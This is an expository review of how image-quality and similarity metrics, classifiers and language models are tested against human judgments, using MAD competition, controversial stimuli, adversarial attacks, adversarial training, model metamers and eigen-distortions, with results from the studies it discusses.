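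PSNR ranked above SSIM here, although SSIM had outperformed MSE in 2008 and PSNR orders altered versions of the same original exactly as MSE does. The two results are compatible because Wang and Simoncelli compared altered versions of one photograph, while a pair from the pool can show two different scenes. Each model's overall rank also depends on its comparisons with fourteen others.

To compare the competition with conventional testing, Ma and colleagues ran both on CSIQ, a database of 866 distorted images made from 30 originals, which already had human ratings. The conventional test ranked the models by how far their predictions were from the ratings. This ranking had a correlation of 0.953 with the competition's ranking by aggressiveness and 0.941 with its ranking by resistance. The competition's rankings on CSIQ were less similar to its rankings on their own large pool, with correlations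 of only 0.618 for aggressiveness and 0.726 for resistance.

So changing the images altered the ranking much more than changing the method did. On a small database where every image has a rating, the competition tells the tester little that an ordinary score would not. Its main advantage seems to be that it makes a huge pool affordable. (None of this measures how many more errors people find in selected pairs than in random ones, which would require showing both to matched groups of judges.)

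### Why a larger pool costs no more judgments

With M models and K levels, people judge M(M − 1)K pairs, regardless of how many images are in the pool. If the pool grew from 94,880 images to ten million, computers would have more images to score, but people would still judge 1,440 pairs.

A larger pool also makes the test harder to pass. Adding images to a level never lowers the attacker's highest score there or raises its lowest, so the gap between the selected images' scores cannot shrink.

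In the most extreme example, Ma and colleagues combined 50 short videos with different sequences of picture quality and stalling to make 37,968,750 streaming clips. Comparing three models at three levels required only 18 pairs, which 30 people each judged in about 20 minutes. The 18 pairs included one in which a model gave a smooth clip the same score as a clip with several interruptions.

The number of image pairs does grow roughly as the square of the number of models. A seventeenth model in the image experiment would add 192 pairs, and a contest among 100 models would need 59,400. Using fewer levels would reduce the number. Rankings from a single level, which required 240 pairs, had correlations of 0.93 and 0.89 with the rankings from all six levels.

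The drawback of this efficiency is that the result is purely relative. Ma and colleagues selected the 1,440 pairs because they were extreme, so the share on which a model failed is not its disagreement rate on the whole pool.

### Classifiers

The idea can also be applied to image classifiers, which output a category instead of a score. In *I Am Going MAD*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) ran eleven classifiers on 168,000 unlabelled photographs collected from Flickr. For each of the 55 pairs of classifiers, they selected 30 photographs on which both were confident and their answers were furthest apart in meaning. (A chihuahua and a watermelon are further apart than two breeds of dog.) Five graduate students then checked whether each of the 1,650 photographs contained what either classifier had named.

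Exactly one of the two classifiers was right on 53.5% of the photographs, and these were the most useful for telling the classifiers apart. Both were right on 32.9%, usually because the photograph showed two things, and both were wrong on 13.6%. The final ranking had a correlation of 0.89 with accuracy on the standard ImageNet test, so it mostly confirmed the conventional order. But PNASNet fell from third to seventh. VGG16BN and ResNet34 had nearly equal ImageNet accuracies (73.36% and 73.31%), but the competition ranked VGG16BN above both ResNet34 and the larger ResNet101.

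Feng, Ding and colleagues (2024) apply the same principle to chatbots in *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition*. They select instructions that two language models answer very differently, then ask people to choose the better response or call the two equal.

### The competition since 2025

Papers that propose a new model of image quality now often include group MAD contests. *DEFNet* (2025), *Image Quality Assessment* (2026) and *HIFC-IQA* (2026) all print pairs from such contests and describe them as favourable to the new model. *SHAMISA* (2026) uses Ma and colleagues' pool, which comes without human ratings, so readers have to judge the printed pairs themselves. Such pairs are good illustrations but weak evidence, since it's easy to pick flattering ones.

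*Viewport-Unaware Blind Omnidirectional Image Quality Assessment* (2026) reports results for 360-degree photographs. When its own model defended, the human ratings of the selected images differed by at most 0.4 points on average. When rival models defended, its model found pairs whose ratings differed by more than 1.2 points.

Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026) ran the most informative recent contest in *JLD*. Their metric, JLD, takes features from an early stage of an image network and weights them by how strongly they affect the network's output, without fitting the weights to human judgments. They used 8,125 distorted images of 65 photographs from KADID-10k, a database with human ratings from 1 to 5. At each of nine levels of the defender's score, they took the roughly 162 images nearest that level and picked the two that were closest to and furthest from their originals by the attacker's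 score. The attacker won if people had rated the "closest" image significantly higher than the "furthest" one.

| Defender | Attacker | Attacker's wins out of 9 | Average gap in human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DISTS | JLD | 6 | not given |
| JLD | DISTS | 6 | not given |
| LPIPS | JLD | 9 | 2.20 |
| JLD | LPIPS | 6 | 0.64 |

The contest with LPIPS mostly gives the same result as an ordinary score. On 387,603 pairs from the same images with a clear human preference, JLD agreed with people 93.3% of the time and LPIPS 82.9%. But the contest also turned up images on which JLD was wrong at six of nine levels, even though LPIPS is the weaker metric.

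DISTS is the more interesting opponent, because it scored 93.0% on those pairs, almost the same as JLD. The competition showed that the two make different mistakes. JLD gives too large a distance when part of an image has shifted, compared with when pixels have jittered. DISTS treats heavy sharpening as if it were as mild as light noise. Someone choosing between them for software that sharpens photographs would learn more from that than from the difference of 0.3 points. (DISTS's designers had trained it on KADID-10k, and Saini and colleagues had used other photographs from the database to choose JLD's settings, so both metrics had an advantage over LPIPS.)

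Saini and colleagues also asked ten people to judge 40 cases where metrics disagreed. The majority agreed with JLD in 24 of the 28 cases that counted for it, and with DISTS in 14 of 26. With so few people and cases, this supports JLD only modestly.

### Errors that both metrics share

A competition looks for images that one metric scores equally and the other scores differently. It doesn't look for pairs that both metrics score equally, even when people see an obvious difference between the images. One possible outcome that Ma and colleagues list is that neither metric fails. They take this to mean that the two metrics agree strongly and that the competition can't tell them apart, but it doesn't mean that either metric is right.

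The colour metric from earlier is an example. People care about shape s, but the metric measures only colour, |c − c′|. Suppose it is the defender and the attacker is another colour metric, (c − c′)². Whenever one is constant, so is the other, so the search finds no disagreement between them, even though both ignore shape.

Suppose the attacker is instead |0.1(s − s′) + 0.9(c − c′)|, which is still a poor metric. With the reference at (0.2, 0.2) and colour fixed at 0.2, the attacker's distance runs from 0 at (0.2, 0.2) to 0.08 at (1, 0.2), so the search selects those two items. Their intended distances are 0 and 0.8, so judges see at once that the defender is wrong. An attacker can therefore expose a defender even if it is quite inaccurate, as long as it responds at all to what the defender ignores.

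Adding metrics narrows the gap but does not close it. A colour patch of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers, and holding one smooth metric's score fixed generally removes one degree of freedom. Holding the scores of 16 metrics fixed still leaves at least 12,272 independent directions in which the patch can begin to change without altering any score. People would notice some of these changes, but a competition among the 16 metrics would not search for them.

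Shared errors are likely in practice, because developers build metrics from similar parts. For example, DISTS and one version of LPIPS both use features from the VGG network, and many metrics are trained on the same few collections of human judgments. Image classifiers share errors too. Wang, Chen and colleagues tested VGG16BN and ResNet34 on ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 natural photographs that classifiers often get wrong, and found that the two gave the same wrong answer on 3,149 of them, or 42%. A competition between those two classifiers would select none of these 3,149 photographs, because it selects only images on which their answers differ. The same problem occurs in translation. When Kovacs and colleagues used one metric to pick translations, six other metrics overrated them too.

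The choice of opposing metrics therefore matters more than their number. A crude pixel-error formula may test a group of metrics built on similar networks better than another such network would, even if the formula matches human judgments less often, because it responds to changes that the networks may all have learned to ignore.

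## Random and searched pairs compared in the same experiment

An experimenter can measure how much a search adds by showing random and searched pairs to matched groups of judges. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (Golan, Guo and colleagues, 2022) did this with faces. Its searched pairs were controversial stimuli, which are built so that several candidate models make different predictions about human judgments. The search separated six models at once, whereas MAD competition compares two metrics at a time.

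### Six networks and three sets of faces

The six models were neural networks with the same architecture, VGG-16. They differed in the tasks and images Golan and colleagues used to train them.

| Training task | Training images |
|---|---|
| Sorting objects into categories | Photographs of objects |
| Identifying people | Photographs of faces |
| Identifying people | Synthetic faces |
| Autoencoding (compressing an image and rebuilding it) | Photographs of faces |
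| Autoencoding | Synthetic faces |
| Inverse rendering | Synthetic faces |

Inverse rendering means recovering, from a picture of a face, the settings that a graphics program used to draw it, such as shape, pose and lighting. The distance between a network's internal responses to two faces serves as a dissimilarity score, so each of the networks provides a learned metric even though none of them learned from human judgments of similarity.

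The synthetic faces came from the Basel Face Model, a program that draws a face from 199 numbers for shape and 199 for texture. Golan and colleagues made three sets of 72 pairs, and no face appeared in more than one pair.

- For the random set, they drew the numbers from the program's standard distribution and paired the faces at random.
- For the systematic set, they spaced the pairs by distance. Each group of six had one pair of identical faces, one pair as different as the limits allowed, and four pairs spread evenly between.
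- For the controversial set, a program adjusted all the faces to separate the six networks' predictions.

Ninety people took part, 30 for each set. On each of twelve screens, they dragged six pairs up or down an axis from "identical" to "maximally different", and they did every screen twice. A network's score was the rank correlation between its ordering of the six pairs and a participant's, averaged over the screens. Nobody knew beforehand which of a network's 16 layers would match people best, so for each participant the analysis used the layer that best predicted the other 29.

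### The search objective

The search supposes that one of the six networks is the true model of human judgment and uses that network's predictions as imaginary data. A useful set of faces is one on which the true model predicts its own data much better than the best rival does. Since nobody knows which network is the true one, the program averages over all six:

$$U(\xi)=\sum_m p(m)\,f\!\left(\psi(\tilde y^{m},\hat y^{m})-\max_{m'\neq m}\psi(\tilde y^{m},\hat y^{m'})\right).$$

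Here ξ is the set of faces and p(m) is the prior probability of network m, which is one in six for each network. The imaginary data ỹ are the distances from one copy of a network, and the predictions ŷ come from a second copy, trained from a different random start. ψ is the average correlation over the screens. Without the second copy, the true model would always predict its own data perfectly, and the program could select faces based on chance results of a single training run.

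The function f(x) = −e^(−10x) directs effort to the networks that are still easy to confuse. Raising the true model's lead over its best rival from 0.1 to 0.2 improves f by 0.23, but raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 improves it by only 0.004. If the rival is ahead by 0.1, f falls to −2.7. (The full version also allows for not knowing which layer is the right one.)

The formula contains no human judgments, so the program can build the whole set before anyone recruits a judge.

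Golan and colleagues first tested the three sets on simulated participants. They took a third copy of each network, added noise to its distances, and checked how often the analysis identified the network that had produced them. The analysis succeeded more often with the controversial set than with the other two, especially when the noise was strong. Adjusting only the texture of the faces worked almost as well as adjusting texture and shape together, while adjusting only the shape worked much worse. The simulation shows that the controversial set can be used to distinguish the candidates. Because every simulated participant was a copy of one of the six candidates, it doesn't show whether the winning candidate would be a good model of people.

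### What the ninety judges' answers showed

Neither the random nor the systematic set showed which network was best. On the systematic set, people agreed closely with one another, and all six networks came near the noise ceiling. Someone who ran only that test could have concluded that all six were nearly perfect models of how people compare faces.

The scoring explains part of this. With six pairs on a screen, the rank correlation is

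$$\rho=1-\frac{\sum d^2}{35},$$

where d is the difference between a pair's place in the network's order and its place in the participant's. Every network gives two identical faces a distance of zero, and most will probably put the most extreme pair last. A network that got only those two pairs right and ordered the other four by chance would have an average Σd² of 10, and so would still score 0.71.

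On the controversial set, the inverse-rendering network predicted people's orderings significantly better than each of the other five. Golan and colleagues then built a second controversial set from a different random start and showed it to 30 new people, and the same network again predicted people's orderings best.

The paper cautions that the winning network had an advantage because it had learned to invert the program that drew the test faces. It also uses scores on the controversial set only to compare models, not to measure how accurate each one is, because the search chose pairs that magnify the differences between them.

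### A larger experiment in 2026

The first caution proved justified. In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with 864 people and new versions of the six networks. They used synthetic faces seen from the front, synthetic faces turned to different angles, and photorealistic faces from the image generator StyleGAN3. For each of these three kinds, they made twelve random sets and twelve controversial ones, and twelve people judged each set. Each controversial set started from the same random seed as one of the random sets.

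| Faces | Random pairs | Controversial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, from the front | No significant differences | Four networks beat the other two |
| Synthetic, turned | Three networks did best, each beating the same two others | Inverse rendering and the autoencoder trained on photographs beat the other four |
| Photorealistic | Face identification trained on photographs beat the other five | Face identification trained on photographs and object sorting beat the other four |

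The first row shows the 2022 experiment. Random pairs again did not separate the networks, even with 144 judges and 864 pairs, so too little data is a less likely explanation than it was with 30 judges and 72 pairs. The controversial pairs again did separate them, but inverse rendering was now one of four good networks instead of the only winner. It is unclear why. Guo and colleagues used many more sets and also changed some training details.

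For turned faces, Guo and colleagues report that the inverse-rendering network outperformed the autoencoder trained on synthetic faces by 0.07 on random pairs (t = 2.6) and by 0.31 on controversial pairs (t = 11.7), measured on a transformed correlation scale. Because a t-statistic grows roughly with the square root of the amount of data, random pairs would have needed about (11.7/2.6)² ≈ 20 times as many judgments to give an equally clear result. They chose this comparison to illustrate a widening gap, and the reduction in judgments will be smaller for many others.

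On photorealistic faces, random pairs were enough to identify a single best network, whereas the controversial pairs found by search did not separate the top two. These faces vary in lighting, background, hair and pose, and the networks apparently respond to that variation differently enough for random pairs to distinguish them. If random pairs fail to separate two metrics, a tester could therefore try a more varied test distribution before building a search.

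For each kind of face, the networks ranked in mostly the same order on random and controversial pairs, but the order changed from one kind of face to another. Inverse rendering was among the best on synthetic faces but not on photorealistic ones, where the network trained to identify people from photographs did best. Across all six conditions, three networks tied for first, and all six networks fell well short of the noise ceiling.

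### Digits and small photographs

The approach began with image classifiers. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, synthesised images that two classifiers put in different categories, and asked people what they saw. If classifier A is meant to see a 7 in image x and classifier B a 3, the image's score is

$$c(x)=\min\{\,p_A(7),\;1-p_A(3),\;p_B(3),\;1-p_B(7)\,\}.$$

Suppose A gives the 7 a probability of 0.95 and the 3 a probability of 0.05, while B gives the 3 0.9 and the 7 0.2. The score is the smallest of 0.95, 1 − 0.05, 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8. The program started from random noise and changed the pixels to raise this score. An image counted as a success if it scored 0.75 or above.

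The first experiment compared nine classifiers of handwritten digits. Thirty people rated 720 controversial images, 20 for each pair of classifiers, mixed with 100 ordinary digits from the standard MNIST test set. For each image, they gave the probability that each of the ten digits was present. The second experiment compared seven classifiers of small photographs from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten categories such as cat, horse and truck. Sixty people took part in two groups of 30, and each group saw 420 controversial images and 60 ordinary ones. In both experiments, unlike the face experiments, the same people saw both controversial and ordinary images.

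The table gives five of the nine digit classifiers, with the correlation between their probabilities and people's ratings.

| Classifier | Error rate on the MNIST test | Correlation, ordinary digits | Correlation, controversial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis by Synthesis | 1.00% | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Gaussian KDE | 3.21% | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Capsule Network, read out by reconstruction | 0.29% | 0.91 | 0.57 |
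| Capsule Network | 0.24% | 0.92 | 0.44 |
| Small VGG | 0.47% | 0.92 | 0.43 |

The first two are generative. They model what images of each digit look like and choose the digit that makes the image most probable. Small VGG and the ordinary Capsule Network learn only to tell the digits apart. When both classifiers in a pair were of this second kind, the controversial images mostly looked like meaningless patterns, so people agreed with neither.

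Analysis by Synthesis came first on controversial images and second from last on ordinary digits. Across all nine digit classifiers, the rank correlation between the two scores is −0.77, so the classifiers that best matched people's judgments on controversial images tended to match them worst on ordinary ones. For the seven photograph classifiers, the correlation is 0.29, which is too weak to mean much with so few classifiers. A version of VGG-16 had the highest score of the seven on ordinary photographs, 0.89, and scored 0.17 on controversial images.

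Golan and colleagues' main ranking, which puts Analysis by Synthesis first, is based on the whole image set, 88% of which was controversial. When they recalculated the scores for other mixtures, Analysis by Synthesis beat the classifiers of the second kind only when controversial images made up the vast majority. The experimenters chose the proportion of controversial images, and it has no basis in ordinary handwriting.

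The instructions may also have affected the scores for photographs. In pilot runs, some people reported that none of the synthetic images contained any category. Golan and colleagues then told participants that every image held hints of at least one category, asked them to rate anything suggestive at 25% or more, and offered a bonus for detecting hard-to-recognise objects. This produced usable ratings but discouraged people from answering that an image showed nothing, which may have been what they thought of some of these images.

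### Sentences

*Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (Golan, Siegelman and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to text. One hundred native English speakers saw pairs of eight-word sentences and chose the one they would be more likely to encounter in speech or writing. Each of nine language models also assigned the sentences probabilities, and its choice was the sentence with the higher probability. The models ranged from a 2-gram model, which is a table of how often one word follows another, to OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019).

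On 90 random pairs of sentences from Reddit, no model did significantly better than any other, and none, including the 2-gram model, fell significantly below the noise ceiling. On average, two models made the same choice on 84.5% of these pairs, so only about 14 of the 90 could favour one model over the other.

Golan and colleagues then searched about 86,000 human-written sentences from Reddit for pairs on which two given models disagreed, and took ten pairs for each of the 36 combinations of models. GPT-2 now matched people significantly better than every other model except RoBERTa, and six of the nine models fell significantly below the noise ceiling. Each model was scored on 80 searched pairs and 90 random ones, so the amount of data cannot explain the difference.

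In a third condition, a program rewrote natural sentences one word at a time to lower their probability under one model without lowering it under another. It turned "Luke has a ton of experience with winning" into "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys", which is much less likely than the original under GPT-2 but not under ELECTRA. These pairs separated the models further.

People also compared natural sentences with their rewritten versions. For every model, they usually preferred the natural sentence, even though the model rated the rewritten one at least as likely. Even when the poor 2-gram model was the opponent guiding the rewriting, people's choices matched GPT-2's ratings in only 22 of 100 judgments.

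The study's clearest example of a hidden failure comes from comparing two ways of computing a sentence's probability with the same network. The usual shortcut, pseudo-log-likelihood, predicts each word or piece of a word from all the others and adds up the results. Golan and colleagues' own method fills in the words one after another in many random orders. On random pairs, the shortcut was at least as good as their method. They then generated 120 pairs on which the two methods disagreed and showed them to 30 people, who agreed with the shortcut much less often.

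The shortcut gives high scores to strings of long, rare words, because each piece of a long word is easy to guess from the rest. With the network BERT, the shortcut scored "Khrushchev schizophrenic so far disproportionately goldfish fished alone" far above "I found so many in things and called", but all 30 people chose the second. Random pairs did not reveal this flaw because ordinary sentences contain few such strings. A program that wrote sentences to maximise the shortcut's score would probably produce many of these strings.

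### Why the scores on searched pairs average 50%

The two models that each searched pair targets always make opposite choices, so exactly one of them is right, whatever a judge answers. The average accuracy of the nine models on these pairs must therefore be 50%, however good or bad the models are. Even nine excellent models that erred on one ordinary pair in a million would average 50%, provided that the search could find enough pairs on which they disagreed. The 2-gram model's score, far below 50%, means that it was right less often than its rivals on pairs chosen because the models disagreed. A model with such a score can still be right most of the time on ordinary sentences, as the 2-gram model was here.

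*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested four image classifiers built to be robust, meaning resistant to small malicious changes to an image. It used 1,008 images, each generated to make two of the four disagree, and collected judgments from 60 people. No classifier agreed with people significantly more or less often than chance, although people's answers were highly predictable from other people's, with noise ceilings of at least 85%. If each answer counts for one classifier or the other, then by the same arithmetic the four scores had to average 50%, so the result shows only that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the rest. They may still do better than chance on ordinary photographs. But because people mostly agreed about what the images showed, the images are good evidence that each classifier makes many errors that people do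 not.

Searched pairs can be harder for judges to agree on than random pairs. At least nine of ten people gave the same answer on 52% of random sentence pairs, 37% of pairs selected from Reddit, and 60% of pairs of rewritten sentences. Selecting real sentences that the models disagree about apparently also selects some that people disagree about.

### From searched pairs to performance in use

These experiments show that models that are indistinguishable on random items may differ greatly on others, and that a search can find those differences using few judgments. They are much weaker evidence about which model to use. In the digit experiment, the model that won on the controversial images made about four times as many errors on the standard test as the Capsule Network, so it would have been a bad choice for reading ordinary handwriting. In the 2026 face experiment, random and searched pairs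 gave mostly the same results, but with either kind, a tester who used only synthetic faces would have picked a network that did poorly on photorealistic ones.

There is more reason to trust the searched score when the metric will be used as an optimisation target, because an optimiser may also leave the range of ordinary images. Even then, a search for controversial stimuli may focus mostly on differences that no optimiser would reach, and like MAD competition it misses errors that all the candidate metrics share.

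None of these studies used the models in an application and measured the results. A direct test would score a dozen or so metrics on random and searched pairs with the same judges, then train a generator with each metric and have new judges compare the outputs. This would show which of the two scores better predicts the quality of the generators. Ding and colleagues did the second half of this test with their eleven metrics, but they compared the results with standard benchmark scores, not scores on searched pairs. The test should also include metrics fitted to human judgments, such as LPIPS. Guo and colleagues deliberately left out such fitting to see what the training task alone produces, so their results may not carry over to fitted metrics.

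## Searching for the errors of a single metric

A tester who has only one metric, or who suspects that all the available metrics share an error, can't find failures by comparing metrics. The tester can still search for failures when human judgments are predictable. If a change to an image is too small to see, people's judgments of the image should stay the same, so a large change in the metric's output is excess sensitivity. If the metric rates two images as identical but they look different to people, the metric has excess invariance.

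### Reversing a ranking with an invisible change

To look for excess sensitivity, the tester starts with a triplet where the judges clearly preferred one copy and the metric agreed. A program repeatedly makes small changes to the preferred copy, each in the direction that most quickly increases its distance from the original under the metric, until the metric ranks the other copy as closer. If nobody can see the changes, the judges would still prefer the same copy, so the metric is now wrong.

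Tiny changes are enough because thousands of them can add up. Let g_i be the rate at which the distance rises with colour value i. Moving every value by ε in the direction that raises the distance increases it by about

$$\varepsilon\sum_i |g_i|,$$

while moving every value by ε up or down at random typically changes it by only

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}.$$

A metric that hardly reacts to random noise may react strongly to an equally faint pattern chosen by a search. The ratio between the two reactions can be as large as the square root of the number of values in the image, which is 111 for a colour patch of 64 by 64 pixels.

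*Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Ghildyal and Liu, 2023) was an early systematic study of such attacks. It used the 12,227 BAPPS test triplets on which all five judges had chosen the same copy. The main attack took up to 30 small steps and moved each colour value by at most about 4 of the 255 levels. A cruder attack took a single step of up to about 6 levels. A third changed only one pixel and used the metric's scores but not its gradients. The last three columns give the share of initially correct rankings that each attack reversed.

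| Metric | Agreed with judges before the attack | Many small steps | Single step | One pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92.4% | 78% | 64% | 82% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 21% | 27% | 67% |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 89.8% | 88% | 77% | 66% |
| WaDIQaM-FR | 83.3% | 99.9% | 87% | 31% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 54% | 70% | 18% |
| Squared pixel error | 79.7% | 24% | 39% | 43% |

Before the attack, LPIPS and DISTS were almost equally accurate. After the main attack, the AlexNet version of LPIPS was still correct on about 20% of all the triplets and DISTS on 72%. Squared pixel error, the least accurate of the six metrics before the attack, was still correct on 61%.

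Squared error's reversals probably come from triplets on which it had rated the two copies almost equal, where any small change to an image alters the order, since squared error is not oversensitive to faint patterns. The share of reversals therefore depends on the triplets as well as on the metric. On PieAPP triplets where more than 85% of judges preferred the same copy, the main attack reversed only 6% of squared error's correct rankings and 4% of DISTS's, at a resolution of 256 by 256. On a set of compressed photographs, where the choices were closer, it reversed 99.5% and 87%. LPIPS did badly on both sets, with 73% and 100% reversed.

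A tester can avoid this problem by dropping the triplet and measuring the distance between an image and its own altered copy. Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, did this for DreamSim with 500 photographs. They limited the total change to the equivalent of about two thirds of a level per colour value in a 224-by-224-pixel image. The average distance still rose from 0 to about 0.6, as large as DreamSim's distance between photographs of visibly different things.

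### When the tester can assume the human answer

If people can't tell the altered copy from the old one, the change can't affect their preference, so the five original votes still apply and no new judgments are needed. But this argument requires evidence that the change is invisible. Ghildyal and Liu judged this by eye, and they chose the limit of 30 steps after looking at the results.

Their one-pixel attack shows why a separate check would help. They considered a change to one pixel suitably imperceptible, but in their printed example, the average error over the whole patch implies that the pixel moved by roughly 88 of the 255 levels. People might well notice that in a patch of clear sky. They would probably still prefer the same copy, since one odd pixel matters little next to heavy blur, but that is now a prediction that a tester should check by asking people.

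An ABX test is a simple way to check whether a change is visible. The judge sees the original and the altered image in random order, then sees one of them again and says which one it was. If judges are right about half the time, they can't see the change. The tester could also show the altered triplet to new judges, which tests the ranking directly and works even for visible changes.

### Attacks that carry over to other metrics

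An attack on one metric often works on others. Ghildyal and Liu attacked the AlexNet version of LPIPS by shifting pixels slightly, and kept 2,726 altered images after discarding those with larger or visible changes. When they tested these images on 18 other metrics, 2% to 31% of correct rankings reversed, depending on the metric. Adding 20 steps of small colour changes raised the range to 10–43%, with the VGG version of LPIPS highest, DISTS at 33% and squared error at 12%.

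These rates are probably higher than for ordinary triplets, because the images came from triplets on which LPIPS had already failed. On PieAPP triplets, a similar transferred attack reversed only 0.4–11% of correct rankings. Still, the metrics share some errors, which a competition between them could miss.

### Training a metric to resist attacks

The usual defence is adversarial training. At every training step, a program finds the small change that does most damage to the network's output, and training then adjusts the network to undo the damage. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, applied this to CLIP, whose description of an image can serve as a similarity metric. One of their two methods minimises

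$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \lVert\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)-\phi(x+\delta)\rVert_2^2,$$

where φ_orig(x) is the original network's description of the image x, φ is the network in training, and δ is a change of at most ε to each colour value. The new network learns to describe the altered image as the old network described the unaltered one. Their other method uses the categories of the training photographs instead. It produced the last two metrics in the table below, which gives agreement with judges before and after an attack that moved each colour value of the reference by up to 4 levels.

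| Metric | NIGHTS | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim (2023) | 96.2% | 0.5% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| CLIP, ordinary training | 87.2% | 0.0% | 68.2% | 0.0% |
| R-LPIPS (2023), an adversarially trained LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 72.8% | 7.0% |
| CLIP, adversarial training (2025) | 92.3% | 81.9% | 74.1% | 26.8% |
| The same, then fitted to NIGHTS | 95.0% | 87.2% | 74.7% | 29.2% |

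(The BAPPS scores are higher than in some other evaluations, so they are best compared only with each other.)

On NIGHTS, DreamSim had the best ordinary score but lost nearly all of it under adversarial search, while the fitted 2025 metric scored one point lower and kept most of its accuracy. Adversarial training also raised CLIP's ordinary score, although it usually lowers a network's accuracy and did lower CLIP's accuracy at classifying photographs. Croce and colleagues suggest that the training makes the network rely on features tied to an image's content, as people do.

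On BAPPS, even the best metric in the table was right on only 29% of attacked triplets, below the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy can fall below 50% because the attack can be designed to produce the wrong answer every time. Part of the loss comes from triplets that were close calls before the attack.

Croce and colleagues also tried the metrics in a filter for pornographic images, which labels a new picture by its nearest neighbour among 1,500 labelled ones. An attacker who knew the network, but not the labelled pictures, altered pornographic images by up to 8 levels so that the filter would label them safe. With DreamSim, the attack reduced the share of pornographic images that the filter caught from 95.6% to 5.4%. With a CLIP network trained by the method in the formula, the share fell from 92.2% to 75.0%. Fitting that network to NIGHTS raised the share caught under attack to 78.8%,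 but the filter then recognised only 78.4% of unaltered safe images, down from 88.6%.

### Building an image that the metric treats as identical

None of these attacks can find excess invariance, since they only search for changes the metric reacts to. Excess invariance can be found with model metamers, the images mentioned earlier that match a network's activations for a real image at one chosen stage. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) gives the following method for building one.

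1. Run a photograph through the network and record its activations A at one stage.
2. Start a new image from random noise and record its activations A′ at the same stage.
3. Change the pixels to reduce ‖A − A′‖/‖A‖, and repeat for 24,000 steps.
4. Accept the image only if its activations match the photograph's better than chance would allow, judged against a million random pairs of training images, and the network puts it in the same category.

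Matching at one stage also matches every later stage, because later stages receive only what that stage passes on. Earlier stages can still differ.

People then saw each image for 0.3 seconds, followed by a noise pattern, and chose one of 16 categories such as dog, chair or truck. With ordinary photographs, they were right nearly 90% of the time. With metamers from the last stages of ten standard vision networks, they did little better than the 6% expected from guessing, although the networks recognised the metamers as easily as the photographs. Results were similar for networks trained without category labels and for networks trained to rely less on texture.

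Feather and colleagues asked people to name a category rather than judge whether the metamer and the original looked the same. They reasoned that a network trained only to recognise objects may rightly ignore a change of pose that people can see. Their test is lenient for a similarity metric. A metamer that people can't recognise as a dog certainly looks different from the original photograph of a dog, but a recognisable metamer could still show a dog in a different pose. A stricter test would ask people whether the metamer or a slightly blurred copy is closer to the original. The metric should choose the metamer, since it assigns almost no distance between the metamer and the original.

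The result matters most for metrics that compare only a network's final description, as CLIP-based metrics do. Croce and colleagues started from a plain grey image and raised its CLIP similarity to a photograph as far as they could. The final image looked like noise when they used ordinary CLIP, but showed recognisable content from the photograph when they used their adversarially trained version. They showed example pictures but did not test this with judges.

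Feather and colleagues also found that every version of adversarial training they tried made late-stage metamers easier to recognise, while training on random changes of the same size did not. Tramèr and colleagues found a trade-off, in which defences against excess sensitivity increased excess invariance. A difference between the tests may explain why these results seem to conflict. Tramèr and colleagues made small changes that altered what a picture showed, whereas a metamer may end up very far from the original photograph.

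A network's resistance to attack was still a poor predictor of how recognisable its metamers would be. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between the two was 0.31, too weak to distinguish from zero. Two modified versions of AlexNet were equally resistant, but people recognised the metamers of one much more often. So even if a metric passes the search for excess sensitivity, a tester still has to search for excess invariance.

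Like people, other networks usually failed to recognise a standard network's late-stage metamers, and their recognition rates closely tracked people's. Many of these errors are therefore peculiar to one network, and a competition with a different network has a good chance of exposing them. The tester can also use other networks to screen metamers cheaply before paying judges.

### The most and least visible changes

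A metamer can be very different from the original image. To test how a metric treats small changes around one image, a tester can use *eigen-distortions*, the two changes to which the metric is most and least sensitive, and measure how well people see them.

Let f(x) be the model's features for the image x, and let ∂f/∂x be the table of how fast each feature changes with each pixel. A change of size α in the direction u moves the features by about

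$$\alpha\sqrt{u^{T}Ju},\qquad J=\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right)^{T}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}.$$

The directions with the largest and smallest values of uᵀJu are the eigenvectors of J with the largest and smallest eigenvalues λ. For a photograph, J is too big to store, but a program can find these eigenvectors by starting from noise and repeatedly multiplying by J. If people notice a change once it moves the features by some fixed amount, the smallest change they notice along an eigenvector is proportional to 1/√λ. A model with eigenvalues of 400 and 1 therefore predicts that the less visible change must be 20 times as large for people to notice it.

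*Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations* measured how easily people see the image changes that a model responds to most and least. Observers saw a photograph and an altered version for one second each, and said which looked more distorted. The experimenters varied the size of the change over 120 trials to find the threshold at which observers were right 75% of the time. They scored each model by the logarithm of the ratio of the threshold for the change it responds to least to the threshold for the change it responds to most, averaged over observers and six photographs. A high score means that people found the first change hard to see and the second easy to see.

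The experiment included three models fitted to the same database of human quality ratings. All three did well on ratings held back from the fitting.

| Model | Fitted parameters | Correlation with held-out ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Four-layer neural network | 436,908 | 0.86 |
| Weighted layers of VGG | 13 | 0.84 |
| Model of early human vision | 12 | 0.82 |

The three models ranked differently when 19 observers viewed their eigen-distortions. The model of early vision, which adjusts to local brightness and contrast as cells in the visual system do, predicted what people see significantly better than the other two, although its correlation with held-out ratings had been the lowest. The weighted VGG model, which works much like LPIPS, predicted people's thresholds somewhat worse than VGG's early layers did without any fitting, a weakness that ordinary held-out testing had not revealed.

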